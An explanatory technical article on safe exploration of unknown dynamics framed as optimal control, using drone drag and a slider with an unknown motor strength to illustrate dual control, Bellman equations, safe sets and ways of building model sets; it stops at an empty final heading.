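# Safe exploration of unknown dynamics as an optimal control problem

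## Learning how a system responds while keeping it within limits

Safe exploration means learning how a system behaves by acting on it, without damaging it or its surroundings. It is needed when a controller, the program that steers a machine or an industrial process, lacks an accurate model of what it steers. The controller needs measurements to improve the model, and its own actions determine which measurements it gets. The most informative actions are often risky. Optimal control theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choosing a system's inputs to minimise an objective function, offers a way to state this conflict precisely and compute with it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, name racing cars, drones and underwater vehicles among the machines that need such methods.

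### A drone with unknown drag

A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, contains every part of the problem. Its state, written x, is a list of numbers from which one can predict what it will do next: position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Its input, written u, is whatever the controller may choose, such as the thrust of the propellers. The dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state from the present state and input:

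x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + noise

Here k counts time steps, and the noise stands for whatever varies unpredictably from one step to the next, such as small gusts.

Part of f is textbook physics. Gravity is the same for every drone, and an engineer can weigh the frame. Air drag is harder to know in advance. Faessler, Franchi and Scaramuzza (2017), in *Differential Flatness of Quadrotor Dynamics Subject to Rotor Drag for Accurate Tracking*, model it as a deceleration proportional to speed. Along a single horizontal axis, their model reduces to roughly

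v(k+1) = v(k) + Δt · [a(k) − d · v(k)] + noise

where v is the speed, a the acceleration that the propellers produce along that axis, Δt the length of a time step and d the drag coefficient. On a 610-gram racing quadrotor they obtained values of d between about 0.24 and 0.54 per second, depending on the axis and the flight path. At 4 metres per second a coefficient of 0.5 means a deceleration of 2 m/s², a fifth of gravity. When the drone flew a circle at that speed under a controller that ignored drag, its root-mean-square position error was 17.5 cm. With drag in the model the error fell to 6.5 cm.

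Researchers still use this linear drag model. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) describes a simulation based on it. In the simulation, a small neural network learned the drag from trajectory data and reduced the error in predicted acceleration by about 70 per cent on test flights.

The drone must also satisfy constraints. A state constraint, such as "stay at least half a metre from the wall", must hold at every time step, not just on average. Input constraints limit the inputs to what the propellers can deliver. A policy is a rule that assigns an input to each state. The cost measures how badly each step went, for example as the squared distance from a reference path, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the controller adds up the cost.

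### Planning with a known model

Suppose first that the controller knows f. It can then choose its inputs by solving an optimal control problem. Leaving noise aside, with a horizon of H steps, that problem is:

minimise the sum of c(xₕ, uₕ) over h = 0, 1, …, H − 1

subject to xₕ₊₁ = f(xₕ, uₕ), with every xₕ inside the state constraints, every uₕ inside the input constraints, and x₀ equal to the present state.

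The solution is a sequence of inputs and the path they should produce. A real drone will drift off that path because of noise and because f is never quite right. Model predictive control (MPC) corrects for this by applying only the first part of the plan, measuring where the drone is, and solving the problem again from there. Computers are now fast enough to do this. Prajapat and colleagues report about 32 milliseconds per control sequence for a simulated racing car. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) reports hardware experiments in which an MPC scheme ran 50 times a second on a computer beside the flight arena. The scheme sent position and heading targets to a palm-sized quadrotor while updating its model of the wind.

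Replanning can correct for small errors in f, but much less so close to a constraint. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 4 m/s, and its propellers can brake it by at most 4 m/s². Drag also slows it, so it stops in 1.51 metres if d is 0.5 and 1.72 metres if d is 0.25. If a controller assumes d is 0.5 and brakes as late as that allows, but d is actually 0.25, the drone will overshoot by about 20 cm. Replanning cannot prevent this because the propellers are already braking as hard as they can. Both values of d lie within the range that Faessler and colleagues measured on one machine.

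### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, the dynamics are unknown, and a learner (the "agent") improves its policy by trying actions. After each action it receives a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues write the aim as minimising an expected sum of costs over an unlimited future, in which a cost t steps away counts only γᵗ as much, for some γ below 1. MPC, by contrast, typically optimises over a finite stretch with a supplied model. The two fields otherwise share most of their objects, such as states, inputs, policies and a cost to add up.

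Model-based reinforcement learning fits an approximation of f to recorded triples of state, input and next state, then plans with it, sometimes by MPC. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly, based on how well it has performed, without approximating f. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) demonstrates a model-free method on a physical quadrotor that began in mid-air with an untrained controller. A policy gradient algorithm, which shifts the policy's parameters in a direction that improves performance, learned the weights that turn position and velocity errors into commands, while a separate safety mechanism protected the vehicle.

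Most reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes. The agent acts for a while, the system is returned to a starting state, and the next trial begins. Resetting a video game is trivial, but resetting a drone may require a person to retrieve it after a crash. A method that relies on resets can therefore work well in a simulator but be useless on a machine that has to keep flying. Prajapat and colleagues study learning along one unbroken trajectory, on the ground that resets outside the laboratory are often very costly or impossible.

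### Bold trials and timid ones

Epsilon-greedy exploration picks a random action some fixed fraction of the time, and R-max treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it would turn out well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that neither of these standard exploration rules has any means of avoiding harmful states, and that following one coherent plan for a long time could do more damage than random actions. On a drone, for example, random thrust commands partly cancel, whereas a sustained tilt builds up speed. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) starts from the premise that a quadrotor will go unstable and crash unless something controls the learning process carefully.

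Forbidding anything risky makes learning slow, because gentle flight yields very weak data. Rearranging the drag equation gives an estimate of d from one time step, and if the noise in speed has standard deviation σ, the error in that estimate is about σ / (Δt · v). Averaging n such measurements divides the error by √n. A drone that never exceeds 0.5 m/s therefore needs 64 times as many measurements as one flying at 4 m/s to estimate d equally well, and hovering perfectly still provides no information about drag.

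Flight data support the same conclusion. Faessler and colleagues found that modelling drag made no difference to tracking below 0.5 m/s. Drag coefficients identified on the faster circular path carried over to a figure-of-eight with almost no loss of accuracy, while coefficients from the figure-of-eight did worse on the circle (8.2 cm of error against 6.5 cm). They recommend identifying drag on a path that excites the drone's velocities as much as possible, but a careful operator would put off that flight until the drag was known.

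Good control can also make a system harder to learn, even where nothing is dangerous. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that running a near-optimal controller does not provide enough information to identify the dynamics. Suppose x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), and the controller always applies u = −K·x. Then x(k+1) = (A − B·K)·x(k), so every pair of A and B with the same value of A − B·K fits the data equally well. To distinguish these pairs, the controller must sometimes depart from this rule.

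### Ignorance and noise

The 64-fold figure concerns epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which measurements can reduce. Noise would remain even if d were known exactly, because the next gust would still be unpredictable. A controller that chooses experiments simply by going where measurements are hardest to predict may therefore end up beside an air vent, where the readings stay unpredictable but do little to improve its estimate of the drag.

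Noise also limits how much exploration can achieve in finite time. Prajapat and colleagues let the user choose how much error to tolerate in what the method learns, but the minimum they allow rises in proportion to the largest possible noise. They also plan for that largest noise at every step, which they acknowledge may be conservative.

### Unknown dynamics and unknown constraints

"Safe exploration" covers two problems that are easy to confuse. In one, the drone's dynamics are unknown. In the other, the dynamics are fully known but the places the drone may go are not, for example because a pillar is missing from the map.

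Many methods solve only the problem of the missing pillar. A number of these come from safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a system by trial while avoiding settings that break a limit. Prajapat and colleagues observe that these methods commonly assume the learner can choose exactly where to measure next and then get there. That is reasonable when f is known, because the drone can fly to a spot it has already cleared and look round the corner. When drag is unknown, the drone will end up somewhere near the spot, and the route may be unsafe. An earlier method by some of the same researchers explores safely without resets, but it needs exact dynamics to steer towards informative states.

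Conversely, the 2025 method learns the dynamics but takes the constraints as given, so it assumes a complete map. A drone carrying an unfamiliar load into an unfamiliar building faces unknown dynamics and unknown constraints at once, and a guarantee for one does not cover the other.

The dynamics of a well-understood machine can also become partly unknown again, for example when a drone picks up a parcel. In experiments for *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), researchers hung 350 grams on a real quadrotor, which raised its mass by 35 per cent. Updating about 100 parameters of its neural network model improved position tracking by 21 per cent on a figure-of-eight and 26 per cent on a circle.

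### What every method has to assume

To guarantee safety, a method first needs some prior knowledge of how the dynamics vary. If f could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring states, a measurement at 2 m/s would carry no information about the dynamics at 2.1 m/s, and the controller could never predict a step it had not already taken. Koller and colleagues state that reliable error bounds are impossible for arbitrary functions. They split f into a known prior model, such as idealised physics, and an unknown error, and assume that both are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in state or input can change the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Even the quadrotor that began with an untrained controller in 2017 relied on a model of vertical flight, with one unknown term for the forces the model left out.

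This assumption deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. On the same circular path, Faessler and colleagues obtained a forward drag coefficient of 0.425 at 2.8 m/s and 0.544 at 4 m/s. They point out that real drag depends on thrust, and their model ignores this dependence. A controller that assumed a constant d and gathered plenty of data at the lower speed would estimate 0.425 with high confidence, but that estimate would be wrong at the higher speed. More slow flights would increase the confidence without correcting the error.

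The second requirement is a safe place to start. Koller and colleagues assume a backup controller and a region of states from which that controller never breaks a constraint. Their example is a simple controller that keeps a car near the middle of its lane. For a drone, it might be a stable hover well away from the walls. Without such a region, the first input is risky because the learning controller has no data yet to judge it by. The region lets it collect its first measurements safely and gives it somewhere to return to. The theory of safe sets makes this idea precise.

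### Where the problem comes from

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the underlying conflict in 1960. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes his work, a controller of an uncertain process has to direct the state towards its objective and also probe the process to improve later control. He called this dual control. Reinforcement learning researchers know the same tension as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task to find the best decision at each stage, yields the optimal dual controller in principle, but the computation is generally intractable because the controller must plan over everything it might learn as well as every state it might reach. Much of the field turned instead to studying when probing has no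 value for control, so that a controller can treat its best estimate as the truth. Other researchers look for optimal solutions in restricted cases, such as the single-input systems in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026).

A controller that both directs and probes a drone can still fly it into a wall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda on accidents in machine learning, listed safe exploration among its problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. Two of the research directions it proposed are close to what control engineers do. Under "bounded exploration", a quadcopter may experiment freely so long as it is high enough for a person or another policy to rescue it. Under "trusted policy oversight", it may dive towards the ground if a policy its designers already trust could pull it out in time.

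*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration more broadly, as minimising undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Its cases are accidents with automated cars in which the main failure was how people and companies used the safety features, rather than how those features worked. Optimal control can't address that kind of failure, but it can help with the narrower problem of choosing the next input, given the information available so far.

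## Writing safe exploration as an optimal control problem

If the dynamics are known, a controller can choose an input from the state alone, but otherwise the best input also depends on what the controller has learned about the dynamics. For example, a drone flying towards a wall can safely brake later after measuring its drag ten thousand times than after measuring it ten times. The exact formulation therefore begins by adding what the controller has learned to the state.

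### Adding the belief to the state

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, given the data so far. For the drone, it could be a normal distribution over the drag coefficient d, with mean m and variance P. Let V(x, belief) be the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from a given state and belief. Then

V(x, belief) = min over u of E[c(x, u) + V(next x, next belief)]

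This is a Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the cost of one step plus the value of whatever follows. The expectation averages over the noise and over the dynamics possible under the belief. With a finite horizon, V also depends on the number of steps left, and dynamic programming computes it backwards from the last step.

Arcari, Hewing and Zeilinger (2019), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, write the equation with the full list of past states and inputs in place of the belief. That list grows at every step. Under certain conditions a belief can replace it without losing anything: the noise and the initial belief are normal, and the unknown parameters enter the dynamics linearly. The belief then stays normal, and its mean and covariance hold everything relevant. For one step of the drag equation, their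 update rule becomes

1/P(new) = 1/P + (Δt · v / σ)²

The last term contains only known quantities, so the controller can calculate the new variance before it flies the step. It cannot calculate the new mean, which depends on the measurement, but it can work out how far the mean is likely to move.

Several fields have arrived at this construction. Environmental scientists call it adaptive management, according to *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020). In reinforcement learning, it is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the optimal policy for this process as an elegant solution to the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

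### How much exploration pays

The Bellman equation has no term that rewards exploration. An informative input is worth choosing only if the better inputs it allows later reduce future cost by more than it increases the current cost.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a system with one state, x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + noise. The controller knows a but has only a belief about b, with mean μ and variance s², and it wants to bring x to zero while paying a penalty U·u² for its input. If it treats its best estimate of b as the truth, it applies

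u = −a·μ·x / (U + μ²)

Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. If the controller minimises the expected cost of the next step instead, the variance enters the denominator:

u = −a·μ·x / (U + μ² + s²)

With a = 1, U = 0, μ = 1 and s = 3, the certainty-equivalent input is −x and the cautious one is −x/10. The controller learns little about b from small inputs, so the variance stays large and the next input is small again. In the extreme case, the controller stops acting and never learns, which control theorists call the turn-off phenomenon.

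The cautious rule is nevertheless optimal when one step remains, because no later decision could use what the controller learns. The solution changes when two steps remain. In the case that Klenske and Hennig plot, the expected cost is lowest at inputs on either side of zero, so the controller does best by deliberately pushing the system. This behavior follows from the equation, without any added incentive to explore.

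Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) calculate the value of such information in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. Their controller measures y = θ·u + noise, where θ is unknown, and holds a normal belief about θ with mean m and variance P. Suppose the future cost has the form m² + λ·P. A measurement that lowers the variance by η also moves the mean by a random amount whose variance is η. On average, m² rises by η and λ·P falls by λ·η, so the expected future cost changes by (1 − λ)·η, which is a reduction only if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the controller can ignore what it might learn and treat its estimate as the truth, even though its inputs still affect how much it learns.

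In another of their examples, the future cost is the larger of P − g and zero, for some threshold g. Once the variance P is below g, reducing it further does not lower the cost, so the optimal controller stops probing even though it still does not know θ exactly.

A λ below 1 would mean that information is harmful, which is impossible with the exact V because a controller can always ignore free information. An approximation of V can produce such a λ, which is a sign that the approximation wrongly discourages learning.

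### The size of the computation

For a system with 4 states and 3 unknown parameters, a normal belief over the parameters needs 3 means and 6 distinct covariance entries, so state and belief together have 4 + 9 = 13 dimensions. The standard numerical method places grid points along each dimension and computes V at every combination. With 20 points per dimension, the grid has 20¹³, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, points, compared with 20⁴ = 160,000 for the state alone. At eight bytes per point, one table of V would fill about 650 petabytes, and each entry requires its own minimisation over inputs.

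Grids also fail for a full drone model with known dynamics, because it has about twelve states. MPC avoids the grid by planning only from the present state. This approach works less well when planning from a belief, because the best later inputs depend on measurements the controller has not yet made. A complete plan would be a tree with a branch for each possible observation.

Arcari and colleagues build such a tree from random samples of the noise and the parameters and update the belief along each branch. Ten samples per step would give 100,000 branches after five steps, so they let the tree branch only for the first few steps and plan the rest of the horizon with each branch's belief fixed. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) also uses sampling and proves that its search converges to the optimal policy given infinitely many samples.

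*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) calls methods like these two implicit. They approximate the Bellman equation, which balances probing and control, and so they keep that balance. Explicit methods simplify the problem in a way that removes the balance, then add a probing term by hand.

Safety constraints make the problem harder. A normal distribution gives some probability to every value of b, however extreme, so no controller that applies a nonzero input can guarantee that the next state will stay within a limit. A controller could in principle limit the probability of harm instead, but *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proves that enforcing such a limit exactly is NP-hard in its setting, so no known algorithm handles every case in reasonable time. The paper's algorithm instead constrains a lower bound on safety, which is still provably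 safe but may rule out some useful exploration.

### The usual replacement

Most work on safe exploration of dynamics therefore solves a different problem. It replaces the belief with a model set, F, which contains all the dynamics still consistent with the prior assumptions and the data. A candidate f is either in the set or out of it, and the planner attaches no probabilities to the members. At each planning time, the controller chooses a policy for the next H steps to

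minimise the sum of c(xₕ, uₕ) along a predicted path, minus ρ · (information expected along that path)

subject to the following, for every f in F and every noise value within its bound:

- xₕ₊₁ = f(xₕ, uₕ) + noise
- xₕ inside the state constraints and uₕ inside the input constraints at every step
- x at step H inside the safe set

The safe set is a region in which the backup controller can keep the system forever, whichever model in F is true. The last condition, returnability, guarantees that if the next planning attempt fails, the controller can still finish the old plan and stay in the safe set. The drone does not have to return between experiments. Prajapat and colleagues replan from wherever the system is after the last useful measurement, as long as a verified way back exists.

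This problem is much smaller because the planner uses the present model set and does not account for how future measurements will shrink it. Learning therefore has no value in the plan unless the information term rewards it. The designer has to guess the term's weight ρ, which stands in for a quantity that the Bellman equation would have computed. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) objects that results can be sensitive to this weight, and that the term may keep rewarding measurements that no longer help the task. Its method uses a weighted term to generate candidate experiments, but carries one out only if it passes a safety check and its predicted extra cost fits within a fixed exploration budget. Because the budget limits only predicted costs, the actual costs may exceed it.

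Prajapat and colleagues do not need a weight. In the basic version of their method, the plan must pass through at least one state and input where the confidence width, the gap between the highest and lowest predictions of the models in F, exceeds a threshold. The plan needs to reach such a point under only one model in F, but it must satisfy the safety constraints under all of them. Researchers call such a plan optimistic about information and pessimistic about safety. Exploration stops when no plan meets both requirements.

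### What a safety guarantee promises

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The main differences for a learning controller show up in three statements:

- All times: the probability that the state stays within its limits at every step is at least 1 − δ.
- Each step: at any given step, the probability that the state is within its limits is at least 1 − ε.
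- Expected total: the expected sum of safety costs over the task is at most a budget ξ.

A ten-minute flight with 50 control steps a second has 30,000 steps. With δ = 0.01, the all-times statement allows at most one flight in a hundred to contain any violation. The per-step statement with ε = 0.01 allows an average of up to 300 unsafe steps per flight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) shows more generally that the expected number of unsafe states over T training steps is at most ε·T. To limit the risk for the whole flight to 1 per cent by adding up per-step risks, a designer would need an ε of about one in three million. The bound describes the worst case. In the paper's experiments, where the researchers had shrunk the permitted region to leave a buffer, the method had no violations in a million training steps.

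The expected-total statement defines a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the form that much of reinforcement learning uses. Wachi and colleagues say it is popular because the safety cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two with a multiplier. But because the constraint applies only to the average, a budget of one unsafe step per flight permits a policy that spends 100 steps against the wall in one flight out of a hundred. Prajapat and colleagues add that CMDP methods typically ensure safety only for the final policy, whereas the accidents that matter here happen during learning.

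An inequality in the survey links these statements: the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. A designer can therefore obtain the all-times guarantee with δ = 0.01 by keeping the expected number below 0.01. This is often far stricter than necessary, since a crash that lasts 100 steps counts as 100 violations.

Even the all-times statement can lead to needless failures if the optimiser is free to use up the permitted risk. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example with known probabilities. One input has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If success is required with probability at least 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each input with probability 0.5, so half the time it uses the input that is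 certain to fail. If only the cost of safe outcomes counts, always choosing the second input does no worse by that measure and succeeds half the time. In a simulation of a delivery robot that had to reach its target with probability 0.6, counting only the cost of safe outcomes also lowered the average cost of successful trips from 21.8 to 19.7.

In the robust problem, the planner cannot improve performance by accepting more risk. In the method of Prajapat and colleagues, δ is the chance that the model set fails to contain the true dynamics. If the set does contain them, every verified plan is safe for every permitted noise value, so the guarantee depends entirely on the model set.

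Naveed and colleagues also give a probabilistic version that draws parameters and disturbances uniformly from their permitted ranges and requires a plan to be safe with a set probability over those draws. That probability may not apply to a particular car, which has only one tyre friction at a time. If that value is in the small fraction for which a plan fails, the plan may fail every time the car follows it.

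### A worked example with one unknown number

Suppose a motor of unknown strength b pushes a slider along a rail:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k)

The controller is given that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and that the noise w never exceeds 0.1 in size. It is not given the true value of b, which is 1. It must keep both x and u between −1 and 1.

Safe exploration first requires a backup controller, here u = −x. Under this controller, the next state is (1 − b)·x + w, whose size is at most 0.5·|x| + 0.1 for every b in the model set. From anywhere in [−0.3, 0.3], the slider therefore stays within 0.25 of the centre, so this interval can serve as the safe set. From either end of the rail, where |x| = 1, the worst-case distances from the centre after one, two and three steps are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the slider is back in the safe set after three steps. Because the backup controller can return the slider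 to the safe set from every permitted position, an input is safe if it keeps the next state between −1 and 1 for every b in the model set and every possible w.

Larger inputs give more informative measurements. After applying u, the controller observes the change in x, which equals b·u + w. Since w can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, the observation confines b to an interval of width 0.2/|u|. Naveed and colleagues prove the general form of this result: two parameter values can be consistent with the same measurement only if their predictions differ by at most twice the error bound. An input of 0.1 gives a width of 2, twice that of the initial interval, so the measurement narrows the initial interval only for some values of w. Only inputs larger than 0.2 in size are certain to narrow it.

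Starting from x = 0, the slider could travel up to 1.5·|u| + 0.1, which must not exceed 1, so the largest safe input is 0.6. Suppose the controller applies this input and the noise is 0.05. The slider moves to 0.65, so b must lie between (0.65 − 0.1)/0.6 ≈ 0.917 and (0.65 + 0.1)/0.6 = 1.25. The model set is now a third of its original width.

With b at most 1.25, the largest safe input from the centre rises to 0.9/1.25 = 0.72. But the slider is now at 0.65 and has enough room on its left for the controller to apply the full u = −1. The next state is certain to lie between −0.70 and −0.17. If the noise is −0.05, the slider lands at −0.40, and the controller can infer from this position that b lies between 0.95 and 1.15.

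| | Position | Interval for b | Largest safe input from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.6 |
| After u = 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.917 to 1.25 | 0.72 |
| After u = −1 | −0.40 | 0.95 to 1.15 | 0.783 |

The last column shows that the controller can safely push harder as it learns enough to rule out the strongest motors, even though the rail and its limits stay the same. Even if b were known to be exactly 1, noise would still limit the largest safe input from the centre to 0.9.

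The second experiment was better than any available at the centre, where an input of 0.72 would have guaranteed a width of 0.28 instead of 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the slider's position. From 0.65, the full push to the left would have been safe even under the original interval for b, which allows it from any position between 0.6 and 1. The first measurement lowered the minimum position to 0.35. A controller that compares experiments only at its present position would miss the better experiment, so the plan should cover the move as well as the measurement.

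Whether these experiments are worthwhile depends on the task. In this example, the Bellman equation is small enough to solve on a grid. If b and w are uniformly distributed, the belief is always uniform over an interval, so the grid needs only three dimensions: x and the interval's two endpoints. With 20 points per dimension, it has 8,000 cells.

Even the grid is unnecessary if the controller only has to hold the slider near the centre, at a cost of x² per step. Under u = −x, ignorance of b adds on average only about 0.00033 per step in the long run. Applying u = 0.6 from the centre adds 0.39 to the expected cost of the next step. Even if that push revealed b exactly, the savings would take about 1,200 steps to offset the added cost, so the exact solution would omit the push in a shorter task. A planner with a large enough information weight would make it anyway. The case for experimenting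 is much stronger if the task requires long moves from the centre, because the two experiments raise the largest safe input by 30 per cent.

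## Building the set of models that fit the data

In the slider example, the only unknown was the motor strength, so the model set was an interval, and two measurements cut its width from 1 to 0.2. Every safety check depended on the true strength lying inside that interval. Real machines usually have several unknown numbers, and sometimes an unknown function, such as how air pushes on a drone near a wall. Set membership, Gaussian processes and neural network ensembles are three ways to build a model set in these cases. Each requires the designer to assume something before the first measurement.

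### Unknown numbers in known equations

Set-membership identification extends the slider's arithmetic to any number of unknown parameters, provided they enter the dynamics linearly. Naveed and colleagues write such dynamics as

z = Φ(x, u)·θ + w

Here θ is the list of unknown parameters, and z is the part of the state's rate of change that the known physics does not explain. The matrix Φ is known and may depend on the state and input in any way, so the method can handle drag that grows with the square of speed, as long as only the coefficient is unknown. The disturbance w is unknown but never exceeds a known bound w̄.

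Computing z directly would mean differentiating the measured states, which amplifies small errors. Naveed and colleagues instead integrate the equation over a short window of length Δ:

Y = F·θ + accumulated disturbance

Y is the change in state over the window minus the change that the known physics predicts. The accumulated disturbance is at most Δ·w̄, and a small allowance for numerical error brings the total bound to some ε. Each window then adds two linear inequalities for every component of the state:

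−ε ≤ Y − F·θ ≤ ε

The values of θ that satisfy every inequality so far form a flat-sided region. The controller minimises and maximises each parameter over this region. Each of these problems is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly even with thousands of inequalities. With p parameters, solving 2p programs gives a box around the region. If ε is a valid bound, the true θ satisfies every inequality and so always lies in the box.

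Suppose the slider's rail may be tilted, which adds a constant push c:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k) + c + w(k)

As before, b lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and w never exceeds 0.1 in size. The offset c is also known to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The controller applies u = 0.4 and the slider moves by 0.42, so 0.4·b + c must lie between 0.32 and 0.52. Neither interval shrinks, because a weak motor helped by the tilt fits this measurement as well as a strong motor working against it. The controller then applies u = −0.4 and the slider moves by −0.36, so −0.4·b + c must lie between −0.46 and −0.26. Together, the inequalities confine b to between 0.725 and 1.225 and c to between −0.07 and 0.13. The second measurement alone would not have narrowed either interval, so a controller that kept only the box after each step and discarded the inequalities would still have the original intervals after both experiments.

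Applying u = 0.4 a thousand times would not have separated b from c either. Control engineers say that such data lack excitation. Finite excitation requires the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of FᵀF over the stored measurements to exceed some positive number. In the example, each F is the pair (u, 1). If u is always 0.4, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, because b and c can change without affecting the data as long as 0.4b + c stays the same. Applying u = 0.4 once and u = −0.4 once raises it to 0.32.

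Persistent excitation is stricter than finite excitation because it requires informative data in every time window of some fixed length, so a drone would have to keep manoeuvring for as long as it operates. Naveed and colleagues assume that the parameters are constant, so old measurements remain valid and finite excitation is enough. If a drone picks up a parcel, however, its parameters change, the earlier inequalities no longer apply, and the controller needs new informative data.

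Excitation affects only the size of the set. Whether the set contains the true parameters depends on ε, because the inequalities can exclude them if ε is too small. If ε is too large, some uncertainty remains however much data the controller collects. For example, if the noise on the original, level rail never exceeds 0.05 but the controller uses ε = 0.1, the interval for b will be at least 0.1 wide even after unlimited measurements at u = 1.

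### Unknown functions

A Gaussian process can model dynamics without an equation for them. The designer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how closely the values of the unknown function at two points should be related. Each point z now combines a state and an input. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the points and ℓ is a length scale. Given measurements y with noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction at a new point has mean μ and variance s²:

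μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

The vector k(z) holds the kernel values between z and each measured point, and the matrix K holds those between the measured points. With one measurement and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation s falls from 1 to 0.10 at the measured point. It is 0.80 one length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away.

Each measurement is informative only about nearby points, so the method needs a lot of data when z has many dimensions. For a drone with 12 states and 4 inputs, z has 16 dimensions, and a grid with just two points per dimension would have 65,536 points. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the amount of computation in a simple implementation also grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data takes eight times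 the work. It therefore helps to use known physics for most of the dynamics and learn only a remainder that depends on a few variables, such as velocity.

To turn these predictions into a model set, Prajapat and colleagues fit one Gaussian process to each component of the next state. A candidate f belongs to the set if, at every z and for every component,

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √β · s(z)

It must also have stayed within the corresponding band after every earlier update, so the set can never grow. The confidence width is 2·√β·s(z). For n state components and a permitted failure probability δ, the multiplier is

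√β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2·ln(n/δ) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics then lie within all the bands, at every state and input and after every update. The determinant grows as data accumulate. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses a related formula that replaces the determinant with the most information that a given number of measurements could provide. This makes it possible to calculate in advance how long exploration could take.

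B is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, and the limits of such sums. If f is the sum of αᵢ·k(·, zᵢ), its squared norm is the sum of αᵢ·αⱼ·k(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs. The norm is large for functions that take large values or change a lot over a short distance. A function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at another far away has a norm of at least about 1.4. If the kernel between the two points is 0.9, the norm must be at least about 4.5. For the squared exponential kernel, such points are just under half a length scale apart.

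The same function can have very different norms under different kernels. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives exact values for three kernels of increasing smoothness. The norm of sin(2πx) between −1 and 1 is 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. The norm of |x|, which has a kink at zero, is 1.5 under the roughest kernel and infinite under the other two. A designer who expects kinks, for example where a robot's foot touches the ground, therefore cannot use a smooth kernel with any finite B.

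### Ensembles of neural networks

An ensemble is a group of neural networks, often five or ten, trained on the same task from different starting weights or on different samples of the data. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread between them is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles can handle large data sets and many dimensions, and once they are trained, the amount of computation per prediction does not depend on how much data they learned from.

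The spread does not necessarily reflect the actual error, since networks trained on the same slow flights may all make the same mistake about fast ones. Recalibration partly corrects this. The designer compares the predictions with held-out measurements and scales the spread so that, say, 95 per cent of those measurements fall inside the band. Some recalibration methods have proven guarantees, but these typically apply to new data that resemble the held-out data, whereas an exploring controller deliberately goes where the data are different. Covering 95 per cent of individual measurements is also a much weaker condition than containing the whole function.

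Prajapat and colleagues' method can use other probabilistic models only if they have an error bound like the one for Gaussian processes. Recalibrating an ensemble does not by itself provide such a bound.

| | Set membership | Gaussian process | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Few measurements, if they excite every parameter | Measurements near every state and input of interest | Usually many |
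| Many dimensions | Manageable if there are few parameters | Difficult without known physics | Manageable |
| Computing cost | Two linear programs per parameter | Grows with the cube of the data in simple versions | Long training, fast prediction |
| Guarantee | Certain, if the equations and error bound are right | Probability 1 − δ, if the kernel, B and noise assumptions are right | None comparable |

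When engineers trust the equations, set membership is the best of these choices, because it needs the least data and gives the strongest guarantee.

### The trouble with B

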